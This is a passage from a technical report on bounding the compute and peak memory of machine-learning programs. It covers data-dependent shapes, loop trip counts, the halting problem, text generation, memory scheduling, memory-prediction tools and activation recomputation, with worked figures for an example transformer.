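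Current tools do not always use this information. PyTorch's *flop_counter.py* (version 2.6) has a formula for attention on packed sequences, whose shape gives the total number of tokens but not the individual lengths. If the counter runs on stand-in tensors without values, it counts every sequence as having the maximum length. For the eight sequences, this gives about 6.67 trillion FLOPs for the layer, 36 per cent above the actual count. Applying the inequality above to the known total of 11,096 tokens gives 5.21 trillion, 6 per cent too high.

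All these figures describe the shapes in the graph, which does not show any padding that kernels may add inside a matrix multiplication.

### Output sizes that depend on values

A token budget does not fix the output size of an operator such as "nonzero", because that size depends on the input's values as well as its shape. The XLA edition of PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes* applies the operator to a 5 × 5 table and reports an output shape of (≤25, 2), meaning at most 25 positions, each with a row and a column number. No smaller bound is sound without more information about the values, since the table might contain no zeros.

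This bound carries over to later operators, and some of them make it looser. Suppose a filter keeps the relevant tokens from a sequence of 4,096 and sends them through the feed-forward part of one layer in the example transformer. Each token takes 268 million FLOPs, so the bound is 1.1 trillion. If the filter keeps only 410 tokens, the actual compute is a tenth of that. Suppose the program then compares all the kept tokens with one another, picks out the pairs that match, and multiplies a row of 4,096 numbers for each pair by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. There could be 4,096², or 16.8 million, matching pairs, so the bound for this step is 563 trillion FLOPs. If 1,000 pairs match, the step takes 0.034 trillion, so after two selections the bound is almost 17,000 times too high.

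Bounding the size of each output separately can also lose the relationship between the sizes. If a program splits 4,096 tokens into those that pass a test and those that fail, each group can contain up to 4,096 tokens, but their sizes always add up to 4,096. Adding the two separate bounds gives 8,192. The overcount can be larger when a mixture-of-experts model divides tokens among many experts.

Developers can avoid much of this looseness by fixing the output size. A program that always keeps the 512 highest-scoring tokens has a static shape. Developers can also declare a limit and stop the program if the data exceeds it. As with a meter, this makes the bound sound, but some runs may stop early. PyTorch's *Troubleshooting GuardOnDataDependentSymNode Errors* (2025) explains that a size from "nonzero" starts with a range from zero to infinity, which a check in the code can narrow.

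NVIDIA's *Dynamic Shapes*, part of the manual for its inference software TensorRT, describes a similar choice for memory. A developer can reserve enough space for the largest possible output, which guarantees that the program will not run out, but according to the manual this upper bound "can be so high that it is useless". They can instead reserve an amount based on experience and let the program fail if the output does not fit. According to OpenXLA, hardware generally implements bounded sizes by padding the output to its limit, so the program uses the extra memory on every run. JAX avoids the problem by rejecting operations during tracing if their output shape depends on values.

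## Whether loops and branches that depend on data can be bounded

Values computed during a run can also decide which operations a program performs and how often it repeats them. For example, a language model generates text until it produces a stop token, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen. A static bound can still cover such a program if every loop has a maximum number of iterations, but the bound may be many times higher than the work the program usually does.

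### What the halting problem rules out

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If one could, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses the procedure to check whether P stops when given its own text. D then loops forever if P stops, and stops if P doesn't. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so the procedure cannot exist.

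This also rules out a general procedure for bounding compute. Suppose a procedure could take any program and input and return a number of steps within which the program will stop, if it stops at all. We could then solve the halting problem by running the program for that many steps, because a program that was still running would never stop.

Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of its outputs, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program ever outputs 1. So if a branch runs a large calculation only when some subprogram outputs 1, no general method can determine whether that calculation will ever run.

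Neither theorem rules out checking whether one program stays under a fixed limit on one input. This can be done by running the program until it finishes or reaches the limit, as a meter does. The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real chip has finitely many states, so a program that runs on it without outside input must eventually stop or start repeating itself. But 80 gigabytes of memory can be in 2^640,000,000,000 states, far too many to search.

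Developers can avoid the halting problem by using a language too weak to express an endless loop. Some such languages fix each loop's trip count before the loop starts, so every program stops, though it may take a very long time. For example, one loop could double a number 100 times, starting from 1, and the next could use the result, about 1.3 × 10^30, as its trip count. If the trip counts have to be constants in the program's text, multiplying them gives the bound.

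Even in a general language, one can still prove bounds for particular programs. The usual method is to find a whole number that falls with every iteration until it reaches some limit. For example, a loop that halves a whole number, rounding down, until it reaches 1 runs at most 12 times if the number starts at 4,096 or less.

Petrie and Aarne found it unclear whether these limits are relevant to AI workloads. The limits probably matter little for the tensor graph itself, because loops over a model's layers have a fixed length and developers have good reason to cap the others. A bound therefore usually exists, but in practice it may be loose. The halting problem matters more for the ordinary program that launches the graph.

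### Rules for combining bounds

If U stands for an upper bound on cost, the rule for a branch is

U(branch) = U(test) + max(U(first arm), U(second arm))

and the rule for a loop that runs at most N times is

U(loop) = N × U(body)

where U(body) is the largest cost of any iteration, including its test. A while loop also needs one extra test at the end, to find out that it should stop. If one loop contains another, the inner loop is part of the outer loop's body, so their trip counts multiply.

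d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, used these rules to compare the compute of models that classify and generate rows of data. For programs in JAX, their counter multiplies the body of a fixed-length loop by its number of iterations and charges each branch at the price of its more expensive arm. For PyTorch programs, it counts the operations that actually run. A JAX program with a branch can therefore get a higher count than a PyTorch program that does the same work.

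The branch rule can be exact or very loose. For example, a program might read one number from its input to choose which of two language models processes a sequence of 4,096 tokens. If both models have the same shape as the example transformer, a forward pass takes 62.6 trillion FLOPs in either one, so the bound is exact, as it would be for routing among experts of equal size. If the second model needs only 6.26 trillion FLOPs, the bound is still 62.6 trillion. That is ten times the actual compute if every sequence goes to the smaller model, and 1.8 times if half of them do.

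Under the two rules alone, putting this branch in a loop over 1,000 sequences gives a bound of 62,600 trillion FLOPs, because they count the arm that uses more compute in every iteration. If the program counts its uses of the larger model and switches permanently to the smaller one after 100, taking that limit into account tightens the provable bound to 11,900 trillion.

The branch rule also assumes that the chip runs only one arm. Google's tutorial suggests jnp.where as one replacement for an ordinary "if" on values that JAX is tracing. This function chooses between two results entry by entry, so the program calculates both, and its FLOP count is the sum of the two arms. If each arm runs a full-sized model, the total is 125 trillion FLOPs instead of 62.6 trillion. If a compiler replaces a branch with this kind of selection after someone has computed a bound, the program can exceed that bound.

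A program can make its amount of arithmetic predictable by computing results whether or not it uses them. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), each cell of a model updates with a probability of 0.8 at each step, but the program does the arithmetic for every cell. The amount of arithmetic is therefore the same whichever cells update, though it is 1.25 times the average amount needed if dormant cells were skipped.

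### Fixed-length scans and while loops

A scan applies the same operations to each slice of an array in turn and passes a state from one iteration to the next. In the source code of JAX (2022), the number of iterations, or trip count, is the size of the array's first dimension or an integer that the developer supplies, and the two must agree if both are present. The state must keep the same shape and element type across iterations. Every iteration therefore works on tensors of the same shapes, and if the body has no branches, a scan over 32 layers takes exactly 32 times as much compute as one layer. JAX passes the scan to the compiler as a single while loop that runs while i < length, where length is the trip count.

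When JAX compiles a function that contains an ordinary Python loop, it unrolls the loop, copying the body into the graph once per iteration. The arithmetic is the same, but the graph contains 32 copies of the layer and no loop.

A general while loop has no stated number of iterations. PyTorch's *while_loop.py* gives an example that adds 1 to a counter and takes the sine of 12 numbers, repeating until the counter reaches 10. The counter is an input tensor whose starting value is not part of the graph. The loop runs 10 times if the counter starts at 0, and 1,000,010 times if it starts at −1,000,000.

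If the counter starts at −33,554,432, the loop never ends. The counter is a 32-bit floating-point number, which cannot represent −33,554,431, so adding 1 rounds back to −33,554,432. A proof that assumed exact arithmetic would wrongly give a trip count of 33,554,442.

Adding an integer counter that starts at zero inside the program and stops the loop at a fixed maximum, whatever the other values are, bounds a loop that depends on data. The maximum is then a sound upper bound on the trip count, though the loop may stop before its computation is complete.

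### How cost tools count loops

*Examem* (2024), a tool that inserts counters into compiled programs, handles loops in three ways, only the first of which gives a static count. If the compiler can work out the trip count, the tool multiplies it by the number of instructions in the body before the program runs. If the trip count becomes known only when the program reaches the loop, the tool adds the loop's total to its counter at that point. Otherwise, it updates the counter on every iteration.

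XLA's built-in cost analysis could in principle do the same multiplication. OpenXLA's *HLO Passes* describes it as computing the FLOP count and memory use of all operations in a program, but gives no rule for loops with either known or unknown trip counts. Leaving out the trip count would cause a large error, because a scan's body appears in the graph only once.

The example transformer gives an idea of the size. At 4,096 tokens, one layer takes 470 million FLOPs per token in the forward pass, and the vocabulary table takes 262 million. JAX also has a setting that unrolls part of a scan, so that each pass through the loop covers several layers. If a tool counted every operation in the graph once and ignored trip counts, it would report the following:

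| How the program repeats the 32 layers | Copies of the layer in the graph | Reported FLOPs per token (billion) | Actual FLOPs per token (billion) | Actual ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 1 | 0.73 | 15.29 | 21 |
| Scan, four layers per pass | 4 | 2.14 | 15.29 | 7.1 |
| Fully unrolled | 32 | 15.29 | 15.29 | 1 |

If the program also ran a million training steps in another scan, the count would be too low by another factor of a million. Developers can test a tool by giving it a small program written both as a scan and in unrolled form. If the unrolled version has a much higher count, the tool is probably ignoring the trip count.

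A cost analysis with this fault could still be good enough for a compiler. XLA uses its cost model mainly to choose which operations to fuse into one kernel, according to thomasjoerg in *Cost Models in XLA GPU*. The compiler only needs to know which option is faster for this, and a missing trip count affects both options equally within a loop. According to JAX's *stages.py* (2022), the cost figures are intended for visualisation and debugging, and compiler optimisations can change the cost drastically.

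*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* avoids part of the problem by applying XLA's analysis to a single step. The paper's XLA and PyTorch counts for a step of another model differed by less than 3 per cent. This suggests that the formulas for individual operators are reliable, but it does not test how either tool would count a long loop.

The trip count a compiler reports for a loop may be an average. LLVM (2025), a widely used set of compiler components, can attach an estimated trip count to a loop, often based on earlier runs, but the actual count may vary widely, according to its documentation. *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018) describes a chip-design tool that cannot determine the trip count of a loop that runs once for each non-zero entry in a matrix. A designer can supply a minimum, maximum and average to get a rough idea of performance. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the only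 safe maximum without further information is 16.8 million, the total number of entries. A smaller maximum would be sound only if the program enforced it.

How often a program enters a loop also matters. The system in *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (2026) counts the while loops in XLA's graph but uses traces of actual runs to find how often the program enters each one. Versions that processed all columns of the atmosphere together entered a certain loop once per call, while a version that processed the columns one at a time entered it once per column.

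### Generating text until a stop token

When a language model generates text, it normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so each token passes through the layers only once. Let p be the number of tokens in the prompt, d the number generated and n = p + d. With causal attention, there are n(n + 1) ÷ 2 pairs of tokens to compare, and the program uses the vocabulary table once for each generated token. For the example transformer, the matrix arithmetic is

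G(p, d) = 12,884,901,888 × n + 524,288 × n(n + 1) ÷ 2 + 262,144,000 × d

*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) uses the same three parts to estimate the compute needed to generate solutions. According to the paper, this count can include one token too many per response, because the model does not have to process the last token it generates. An upper bound remains valid with this small overcount.

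With a prompt of 500 tokens, a fairly short answer might have 350 tokens. If the prompt and answer together are limited to 4,000 tokens, the answer can have up to 3,500, and with a limit of 32,768 it can have up to 32,268. The last column of the table uses two FLOPs per parameter for each token in the prompt and answer, a simpler rule from *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025).

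| Tokens generated | FLOPs (trillion) | Ratio to the 350-token answer | Simpler rule (trillion FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 11.2 | 1 | 11.2 |
| 3,500 | 56.7 | 5.0 | 52.6 |
| 32,268 | 712 | 63 | 431 |

The lower limit allows ten times as many tokens as a typical answer, but its bound is only five times the typical compute because both answers need the same work on the prompt. The higher limit gives a bound 63 times the typical compute. The simpler rule is accurate for short answers, but it is about 40 per cent too low at the maximum length, which determines the bound, because attention accounts for much of the work there.

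A certificate must also show that the program stores the keys and values. If the program reprocessed the whole text for every new token, a 350-token answer would require running about 236,000 tokens through the layers instead of 850.

### Early exit and repeated blocks

Some models stop partway through their layers if an early prediction looks reliable enough. This can reduce typical compute while raising the provable maximum, because the bound has to assume that every layer runs and also has to include the tests. Suppose the example transformer applies its vocabulary table after every layer and stops for the whole sequence once it is confident. It uses 23.4 billion FLOPs per token if it runs all 32 layers, 53 per cent more than the ordinary model, and 5.9 billion if it stops after eight.

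Other models repeat one block of layers until the result hardly changes. The number of repetitions is bounded if each one is guaranteed to shrink the change by at least a fixed proportion. If the change starts at 1 and shrinks by at least 10 per cent each time, it falls to 0.001 or less within 66 more repetitions. If it shrinks by only 1 per cent each time, this can take 688. But training does not normally guarantee any shrinkage, and rounding can stop the change from reaching a very small target, so developers also need a cap on the number of repetitions.

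Measuring a loop's compute on some inputs does not bound its compute on others. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) counts the FLOPs a search uses until a move first passes its stopping test. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but a harder problem could need more moves.

The number of repetitions can also be random. In training for *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the program draws the number of loops from a distribution with an average of 6.5, and the expected cost per step depends only on that average. As an illustration, let each of a million steps draw its number independently and evenly from 1 to 12, which also averages 6.5. A sound bound has to allow 12 loops every time, 1.85 times the expected number. But by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of an average above 6.55 is at most

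exp(−2 × 10^6 × 0.05² ÷ 11²)

or less than one in 10^17. A regulator might reasonably accept a bound that fails so rarely, provided that the developer could not choose the random numbers. If the developer fixes the starting point of the random number generator in advance, anyone can generate all million numbers before training and add them up. The total is then exact.

### Reinforcement learning with sampled outputs

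In reinforcement learning, a language model generates responses, another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The amount of training data therefore depends on how much text the model generates. A forward and backward pass over a response takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so the total for each response is about 4 × G(p, d) if training uses the response once and scoring takes little arithmetic.

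With 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens and eight responses to each, a step takes 3.6 × 10^17 FLOPs if every response has the typical 350 tokens, and 1.8 × 10^18 if every response reaches the maximum of 3,500. Limiting the total number of generated tokens gives a much tighter bound, as it did for batches of uneven length. If the program stops generating after 2.8 million tokens, an average of 350 per response, the step takes the most compute when 800 responses reach 3,500 tokens and the others are empty. The bound is then 3.7 × 10^17 FLOPs, about 3 per cent above the typical figure.

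A program may also discard responses that fail a test and try again until one passes. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, this takes 100 attempts on average, but no finite number is certain to be enough. A cap of 1,000 attempts gives a bound ten times the average, and about one run in 23,000 would still end without a passing response. If the model can't solve the problem at all, a program without a cap will never stop.

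### The loop outside the graph

A training run is usually a Python program that runs on an ordinary processor, the host, and repeatedly calls a compiled graph of one training step. Between calls, the host can load data, save checkpoints and decide whether to continue. Compiling one step and reusing it also keeps the graph small. Unrolling even the 403-node graph of GPT-2's forward pass for a million steps would produce 403 million nodes.

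The graph covers only one step, so d'Hondt and colleagues add the cost of a compiled function each time the host calls it. This gives a total only as the run proceeds. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* likewise reports the FLOPs for a single search iteration, so a total would require the number of iterations.

The host program can contain any Python code, including a loop that trains until the model's error falls below a target. The step's graph doesn't show whether the error will ever get that low, and the halting problem rules out a general method for analysing such host programs. Developers could move the training loop into the graph as a fixed-length scan, but the host could still call a 1,000-step scan any number of times. A scan that covered the whole run would prevent the host from saving checkpoints or changing the data during training.

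A simpler approach is to let the host run any code but limit how many times it can launch each graph. This works like the meter that checks its budget once per training step. The security processor that Petrie and Aarne propose could enforce the limit without analysing the Python program.

Each graph needs its own launch limit. Suppose the host launches a million training steps of the example transformer, for at most 4.65 × 10^22 FLOPs, and also generates a billion tokens with a small graph that produces one token per launch and takes at most 15.3 billion FLOPs for its matrix arithmetic. Generation adds only 1.5 × 10^19 FLOPs to the total bound. A single limit of 1.001 billion launches for both graphs would require counting every launch as a full training step, which would raise the bound to 4.65 × 10^25 FLOPs, a thousand times higher than with separate limits.

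## Whether peak memory can be derived, and what recomputation changes

A program does the same total arithmetic in every valid order of operations, but its peak memory can change with the order, which determines which tensors are in memory at the same time. *On Characterizing the Data Access Complexity of Programs*, by Elango, Rastello and colleagues, describes a similar contrast for data movement. Reordering a program's loops can change how often it fetches data from main memory, and the total for the whole program is not simply the sum of the data accesses its parts need.

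On its own, the computation graph gives only a loose bound on peak memory. A tight bound also requires the order in which the operations run and each tensor's address. Once a compiler has fixed both, the peak is easy to calculate and check.

### Two valid orders with different peaks

A program has to keep a tensor in memory from the operation that creates it until the last operation that uses it. This period is the tensor's lifetime. Steiner, Elhoushi and colleagues (2023), in *MODeL*, show why lifetimes matter with a graph of four operations and six tensors:

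- Operation 1 reads A (10 MB) and produces B (10 MB) and C (20 MB).
- Operation 2 reads B and produces D (30 MB).
- Operation 3 reads C and produces E (5 MB).
- Operation 4 reads D and E and produces F (10 MB).

Operations 2 and 3 do not depend on each other, so either can run first. While an operation runs, memory must hold its inputs, its outputs and any tensor that a later operation still needs.

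| Step | Operation 2 first | In memory | Operation 3 first | In memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operation 1 | A, B, C: 40 MB | Operation 1 | A, B, C: 40 MB |
| 2 | Operation 2 | B, C, D: 60 MB | Operation 3 | B, C, E: 35 MB |
| 3 | Operation 3 | C, D, E: 55 MB | Operation 2 | B, D, E: 45 MB |
| 4 | Operation 4 | D, E, F: 45 MB | Operation 4 | D, E, F: 45 MB |

Running operation 3 first lowers the peak from 60 MB to 45 MB, because it replaces a 20 MB tensor with a 5 MB one before operation 2 creates its large output. No order can go below 45 MB, since operation 4 needs D, E and F in memory at the same time.

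A chip might also run operations 2 and 3 at the same time. B, C, D and E would then be in memory together and take up 65 MB, more than in either sequence. A bound that considers only one operation at a time can therefore fail on a chip that overlaps them.

### Gaps between tensors

A tensor normally occupies one unbroken range of addresses, so free memory scattered in small pieces may be unusable, a problem known as fragmentation. Suppose the program above runs operation 3 before operation 2 and places each new tensor at the lowest address where it fits. A occupies 0 to 10 MB, B 10 to 20 and C 20 to 40. After operation 1, A's range is free, and E takes the first 5 MB of it. C's range is free after operation 3. D then needs 30 MB, but only 5 MB remain below B, so D goes above B, from 20 to 50 MB. The program needs 50 MB of memory, although its tensors never total more than 45 MB at once. If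 operation 2 runs before operation 3, the same placement rule needs 70 MB for 60 MB of tensors.

A planner given every lifetime in advance can avoid the gap. It can put E at 0 to 5 MB, B at 5 to 15, C at 15 to 35 and A at 35 to 45. D later takes the range from 15 to 45 and F reuses B's range, so everything fits in 45 MB.

PyTorch chooses memory addresses while the program runs. *xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025) explains that PyTorch's allocator often rounds tensor sizes up to a multiple of 512 bytes, requests larger blocks from the GPU than it immediately needs, and keeps those blocks for reuse after their tensors are freed. In one of the paper's examples, the same tensors need 118 MB or 196 MB depending on when the program releases one of them. Steiner and colleagues found that when PyTorch's reserved memory peaked, the share holding no tensors averaged 7.8 per cent across ten models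 with one training example per batch. With 32 examples, it averaged 21.3 per cent, which means reserving 27 per cent more memory than the tensors occupy.

### Finding a plan and checking one

Steiner and colleagues cite earlier proofs that finding the order with the lowest peak memory is NP-complete and that finding the best addresses is NP-hard. This means no known method is fast on every graph. Earlier methods that searched through possible orders took time proportional to n × 2ⁿ for n operations. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network with 118 operations, that is about 4 × 10^37 steps.

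Real networks are often easier than the worst case. Steiner and colleagues wrote the problem as an integer linear program, a set of linear constraints on whole numbers that standard software can solve. For each tensor and step, one variable records whether the computation creates the tensor at that step, and another whether it keeps the tensor from an earlier step. Each tensor must be created exactly once, and an operation's inputs must be in memory before it runs. Each tensor also gets a starting address, and two tensors that are ever in memory together must not overlap. The solver minimises the highest address in use.

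This took 7.4 seconds on average and 18.1 seconds at most, for networks of up to 2,116 operators. It removed all fragmentation and reduced peak memory in training by an average of 31.4 per cent at a batch size of 1 and 32.8 per cent at 32. Reordering alone saved 23.9 and 11.7 per cent. Activations from the forward pass must stay in memory until the backward pass in any order, so reordering mainly changes when the program computes and applies the weight gradients. These gradients stay the same size as the batch grows, so they take up a smaller share of memory in large batches.

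To prove compliance, a developer can use any valid plan with a peak below the limit, not necessarily the best one. A checker goes through the operations in order and confirms that each one's inputs are still in memory. It also confirms that tensors with overlapping lifetimes have separate address ranges, then compares the highest address with the limit. The GPT-2 graph described earlier has 403 nodes with one tensor each, which gives 81,003 pairs to check. The hardness of finding the best plan matters only when the best one the developer has found is over the limit, because failing to find a smaller plan does not prove that none exists.

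### Bounds for one plan and for any schedule

The six-tensor graph has several valid bounds, each with different conditions:

| What the program may do | Bound on memory for tensors |
|---|---|
| Run operation 3 before operation 2, with planned addresses | 45 MB |
| Run the operations in either order, one at a time | 60 MB |
| Also run operations 2 and 3 at the same time | 65 MB |
| Use any schedule that creates each tensor once | 85 MB |

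The 60 MB and 65 MB bounds assume no gaps between tensors. The last bound is the sum of all six sizes, which Steiner and colleagues use as the worst case in their formulation. It holds even if nothing is freed, so it can be computed without knowing the schedule. It still fails if the program makes temporary arrays missing from the graph, or if the allocator reserves more than each tensor needs.

Changing shapes are less of a problem for a fixed plan. Steiner and colleagues suggest planning for the largest case, such as the longest sentence. A layout with room for every tensor at its maximum size also works for smaller inputs. When the example transformer generates text, the stored keys and values take 524,288 bytes per token at two bytes per number. A limit of 32,768 tokens requires a slot of 17.2 GB, most of which will be empty after a short answer.

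### Memory for training the example transformer

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) divides training memory into the persistent training state, which includes the parameters and the optimiser's data, and the working memory that the calculations need. It warns that counting parameter bytes does not fully predict peak memory.

The persistent part depends on the number formats. *MegaTrain* (2026), which describes a system for training very large models on a single GPU, gives a common recipe with 16-bit weights and gradients and 32-bit running averages for the Adam optimiser. For the example transformer's 6,573,522,944 parameters, this gives:

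| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 13.1 |
| Gradient | 2 | 13.1 |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 52.6 |
| All together | 12 | 78.9 |

The optimiser's running averages take up two thirds of this memory. Plain gradient descent keeps none and would need only 26.3 GB. Some recipes also keep a 32-bit copy of every weight, which raises the total to 105.2 GB. A certificate for peak memory therefore has to specify the optimiser and the number formats as well as the parameter count.

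Developers often divide this state among several devices. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (2026) describes how a memory estimate has to reflect the method of division. Developers may split each matrix, give each device different layers, or spread the parameters and optimiser state across devices that process different data. The example's state would take 9.9 GB per device if split evenly across eight devices. But if each device collects a layer's complete weights just before using them, it needs another 0.4 GB, so an eighth of the total is not a sound upper bound for one device.

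The activations add to this. For each token, the backward pass through a layer needs the inputs and outputs of both normalisation steps, the queries, keys and values, the attention output, and the feed-forward part's wide rows before and after its activation function. These total 16 rows of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 bytes. One sequence of 4,096 tokens therefore takes 0.54 GB per layer, or 17.2 GB for all 32 layers.

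This assumes that the attention kernel never stores the full table of attention weights. With 32 heads, the table would take another 1.07 GB per layer, or 34.4 GB in total. Many fused kernels calculate the table in small pieces and discard each one, so a graph that shows it as an ordinary tensor can greatly overstate the memory used. In inference, the program can discard most activations immediately, and the most it needs to hold at one time is about 0.3 GB. Summing the same 17.2 GB of tensors as if none were freed would give a bound 57 times as high.

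Kernels also use temporary workspace memory. *MegaTrain* describes this memory as "hard to bound" and assumes that it stays below a constant. A sound bound needs a stated limit on this memory for every kernel, which the kernel's developer must provide or the system must enforce.

### How accurate memory predictors are

Most published evidence concerns estimates for PyTorch programs, where the allocator makes its decisions during the run. An early predictor, DNNMem (Gao and colleagues, 2020), used a memory formula for each operator in the computation graph and simulated a basic version of the framework's allocator. Its code is not public, so Shi and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description to compare it with their own tool.

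*Accurate GPU Memory Prediction for Deep Learning Jobs through Dynamic Analysis* (Shi and Elkhatib, 2025), which preceded *xMem*, presents VeritasEst, a method that is dynamic rather than static. VeritasEst runs the first few iterations of the training program on a CPU and records when the program allocates and releases memory. It then adjusts the timings to match a GPU and replays the events through a simulation of PyTorch's allocator.

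The main experiment covered 16 image-recognition networks and five optimisers in 3,360 runs. VeritasEst had a median error of 5.46 per cent, but 13.59 per cent of its estimates failed. An estimate failed if the tool misjudged whether the program would fit on the GPU, or if the program ran out of memory when given only the estimated amount. DNNMem's median error was 16.76 per cent with plain gradient descent and 23.60 per cent with Adam.

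xMem applies the same approach to transformers too. Shi and colleagues tested it on 25 models in 5,209 runs, and its median error was about 3 per cent for image-recognition networks and 4 per cent for transformers. They tried three larger language models on an A100:

| Model | xMem error | DNNMem error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 9.0% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.0% | 37% |
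| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.3% | 44.6% |

These tests used one training example per batch and optimisers that need little memory. The tool does not yet handle training across several GPUs.

In the main experiment on 22 models, xMem's median error was below 10 per cent for every model, but for ten of them at least one estimate in ten failed. An estimate that is 1 per cent too low is very accurate, but a program limited to that amount of memory will crash. The developer could add a margin, but a margin based on past errors does not guarantee that the next program will fit.

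Shi and colleagues criticise static graphs of the model for leaving out the memory that the optimiser needs. This omission is consistent with DNNMem's larger error with Adam. They also say that these graphs don't capture the effects of small changes in the surrounding code, such as where the program clears the previous step's gradients. In the example transformer, clearing them at the start of a step would give a peak of about 83 GB for one sequence, excluding workspace. Clearing them just before the backward pass would raise the peak to about 96 GB, because the old gradients would still be in memory once all the activations were there.

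Running a few iterations first can miss the peak, which may come later than the iterations that xMem observes, as Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management*. They also tested PyTorch's FakeTensor, which propagates shapes through a model without allocating real arrays, on 2,030 configurations of image models. It consistently underestimated memory use, with a median error of 1.16 GB and an error of at least 6.82 GB for 1 per cent of runs. It left out optimiser state, intermediate buffers and the allocator's reserves. They suggest adding a margin of 4 GB, but by their figures this would still be too little for a few per cent of runs.

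Formulas for training on many devices can instead overestimate memory. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Calculon, a simulator that calculates memory from equations, on 20 configurations that had fitted on real 64 GiB chips. Calculon wrongly predicted that seven of them would not fit. Some of its estimates without recomputation were 13 to 29 GiB too high. After Dong and colleagues adapted it to two types of chip, its average error was between 12.6 and 16.0 per cent on the same configurations they had used to tune it. It ranked the configurations by memory almost perfectly, so it can help a developer choose between plans, but it can't guarantee that a plan will fit.

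### Compilers that fix allocations in advance

These predictors have to estimate what an allocator will do, but a compiler that makes the allocation decisions itself can calculate peak memory. If the graph covers the whole training step, it includes the optimiser's tensors, and the compiled schedule determines when the program clears the gradients. The criticism of static graphs therefore applies to graphs that leave out part of the program, not to a complete step with a fixed memory plan.

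*Meganeura*, which compiles the whole training step, follows this approach. The runtime works out how long each buffer is needed. Temporary tensors can share memory if their lifetimes don't overlap, while parameters, gradients and other persistent data stay in place.

*te-comp* (2026) describes a compiler for neural networks on microcontrollers, which have very little memory. The compiler records the first and last use of each tensor, sorts the tensors by size, and places each at the lowest address that conflicts with no other. It attaches the peak to the compiled function. The program's total memory is this peak plus a separate scratch area. This method may miss the best layout, but it still gives a valid bound for the layout it finds.

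On GPUs, some memory lies outside the graph. *Xema* (2026), which covers systems that generate images and video, finds each tensor's lifetime by running a program once with stand-in tensors, which works because the program's control flow does not depend on its data. The planner treats each tensor as a rectangle, with its lifetime as the width and its size as the height, and packs the rectangles as low as it can. It does not account for all the memory that NVIDIA's software reserves or that communication between GPUs requires. This is typically a few hundred megabytes, so the system sets aside a margin for it.

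Commercial compilers already reject some programs for using too much memory. XLA checks whether all of a program's static allocations will fit on a TPU, Google's AI chip. In one sample error message from OpenXLA, a program needs 49.34 GB on a chip with 32 GB. AWS's *NCC_EOOM001* documents a similar error for Amazon's chips. Their compiler counts input and output tensors, scratch memory and data that does not fit in the small on-chip memory.

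A program that passes such a check can still fail to load. According to OpenXLA, other data may already occupy too much of the chip's memory, or the free memory may be split into pieces that are too small. OpenXLA's *Memory Viewer Tool* warns that the memory profile of one compiled module omits later allocations by other modules. A certificate that bounds memory use on the whole device would have to add up the memory of every program that can be loaded at the same time and the runtime's own reserve. The device would also have to reject memory requests beyond those amounts.

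### How recomputation reduces memory

A program can discard some activations and recompute them during the backward pass instead of storing them all until then. The tensors it keeps as starting points for recomputation are called checkpoints, which are different from the saved copies of a model used to resume training.

Suppose a chain has n layers, each producing one activation of size a. Keeping them all takes n × a. If the program keeps only every k-th activation, it stores n/k checkpoints. When the backward pass reaches a block of k layers, the program starts from the checkpoint before that block, recomputes the block's k activations, uses them and discards them. The peak is about

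M(k) = a × (n/k + k)

The product of n/k and k is n, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best k is therefore √n, which gives a peak of 2a√n. For 100 layers, the program keeps 10 checkpoints and at most 10 recomputed activations, so it needs a fifth of the memory required to store all 100 activations. Each layer runs forward at most twice, so the extra arithmetic is at most one forward pass.

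In a transformer, the best spacing between checkpoints is shorter than the square root of the number of layers, because a layer's input is much smaller than the activations the backward pass needs from inside the layer. In the 32-layer example transformer, a checkpoint takes one row per token and a layer's full activations take 16. With a checkpoint every k layers, the peak is about 32/k + 16k rows per token. This is 48 rows for k = 1 or k = 2 and about 102 rows for k = 6, which is close to the square root of 32. Keeping everything takes 512 rows. Storing one input per layer, which *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* calls full recomputation, reduces activation memory for one sequence from 17.2 GB to 1.6 GB.

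Running the forward pass again adds two FLOPs per parameter per token to the usual two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass:

2 + 4 + 2 = 8 FLOPs per parameter per token

The total rises by a third, from 6 to 8. In the example transformer, it rises from 45.9 billion to 61.2 billion FLOPs per token with attention included. The new total is slightly lower if the program recomputes the layers but not the final multiplication by the vocabulary table.

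A program can also recompute only the parts that save the most memory for the least work. In the example transformer, recomputing the attention scores instead of storing the tables of attention weights saves 34.4 GB per sequence and adds 1.07 billion FLOPs per token, about 2 per cent. When a fused kernel recomputes the scores internally, the repeated multiplication is not a separate node in the graph, so the cost table has to include it.

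Dong and colleagues compared nine pairs of training configurations that differed only in whether they used recomputation. On both NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, recomputation lowered peak memory and lengthened the training step in all nine.

### Evicting tensors during the run

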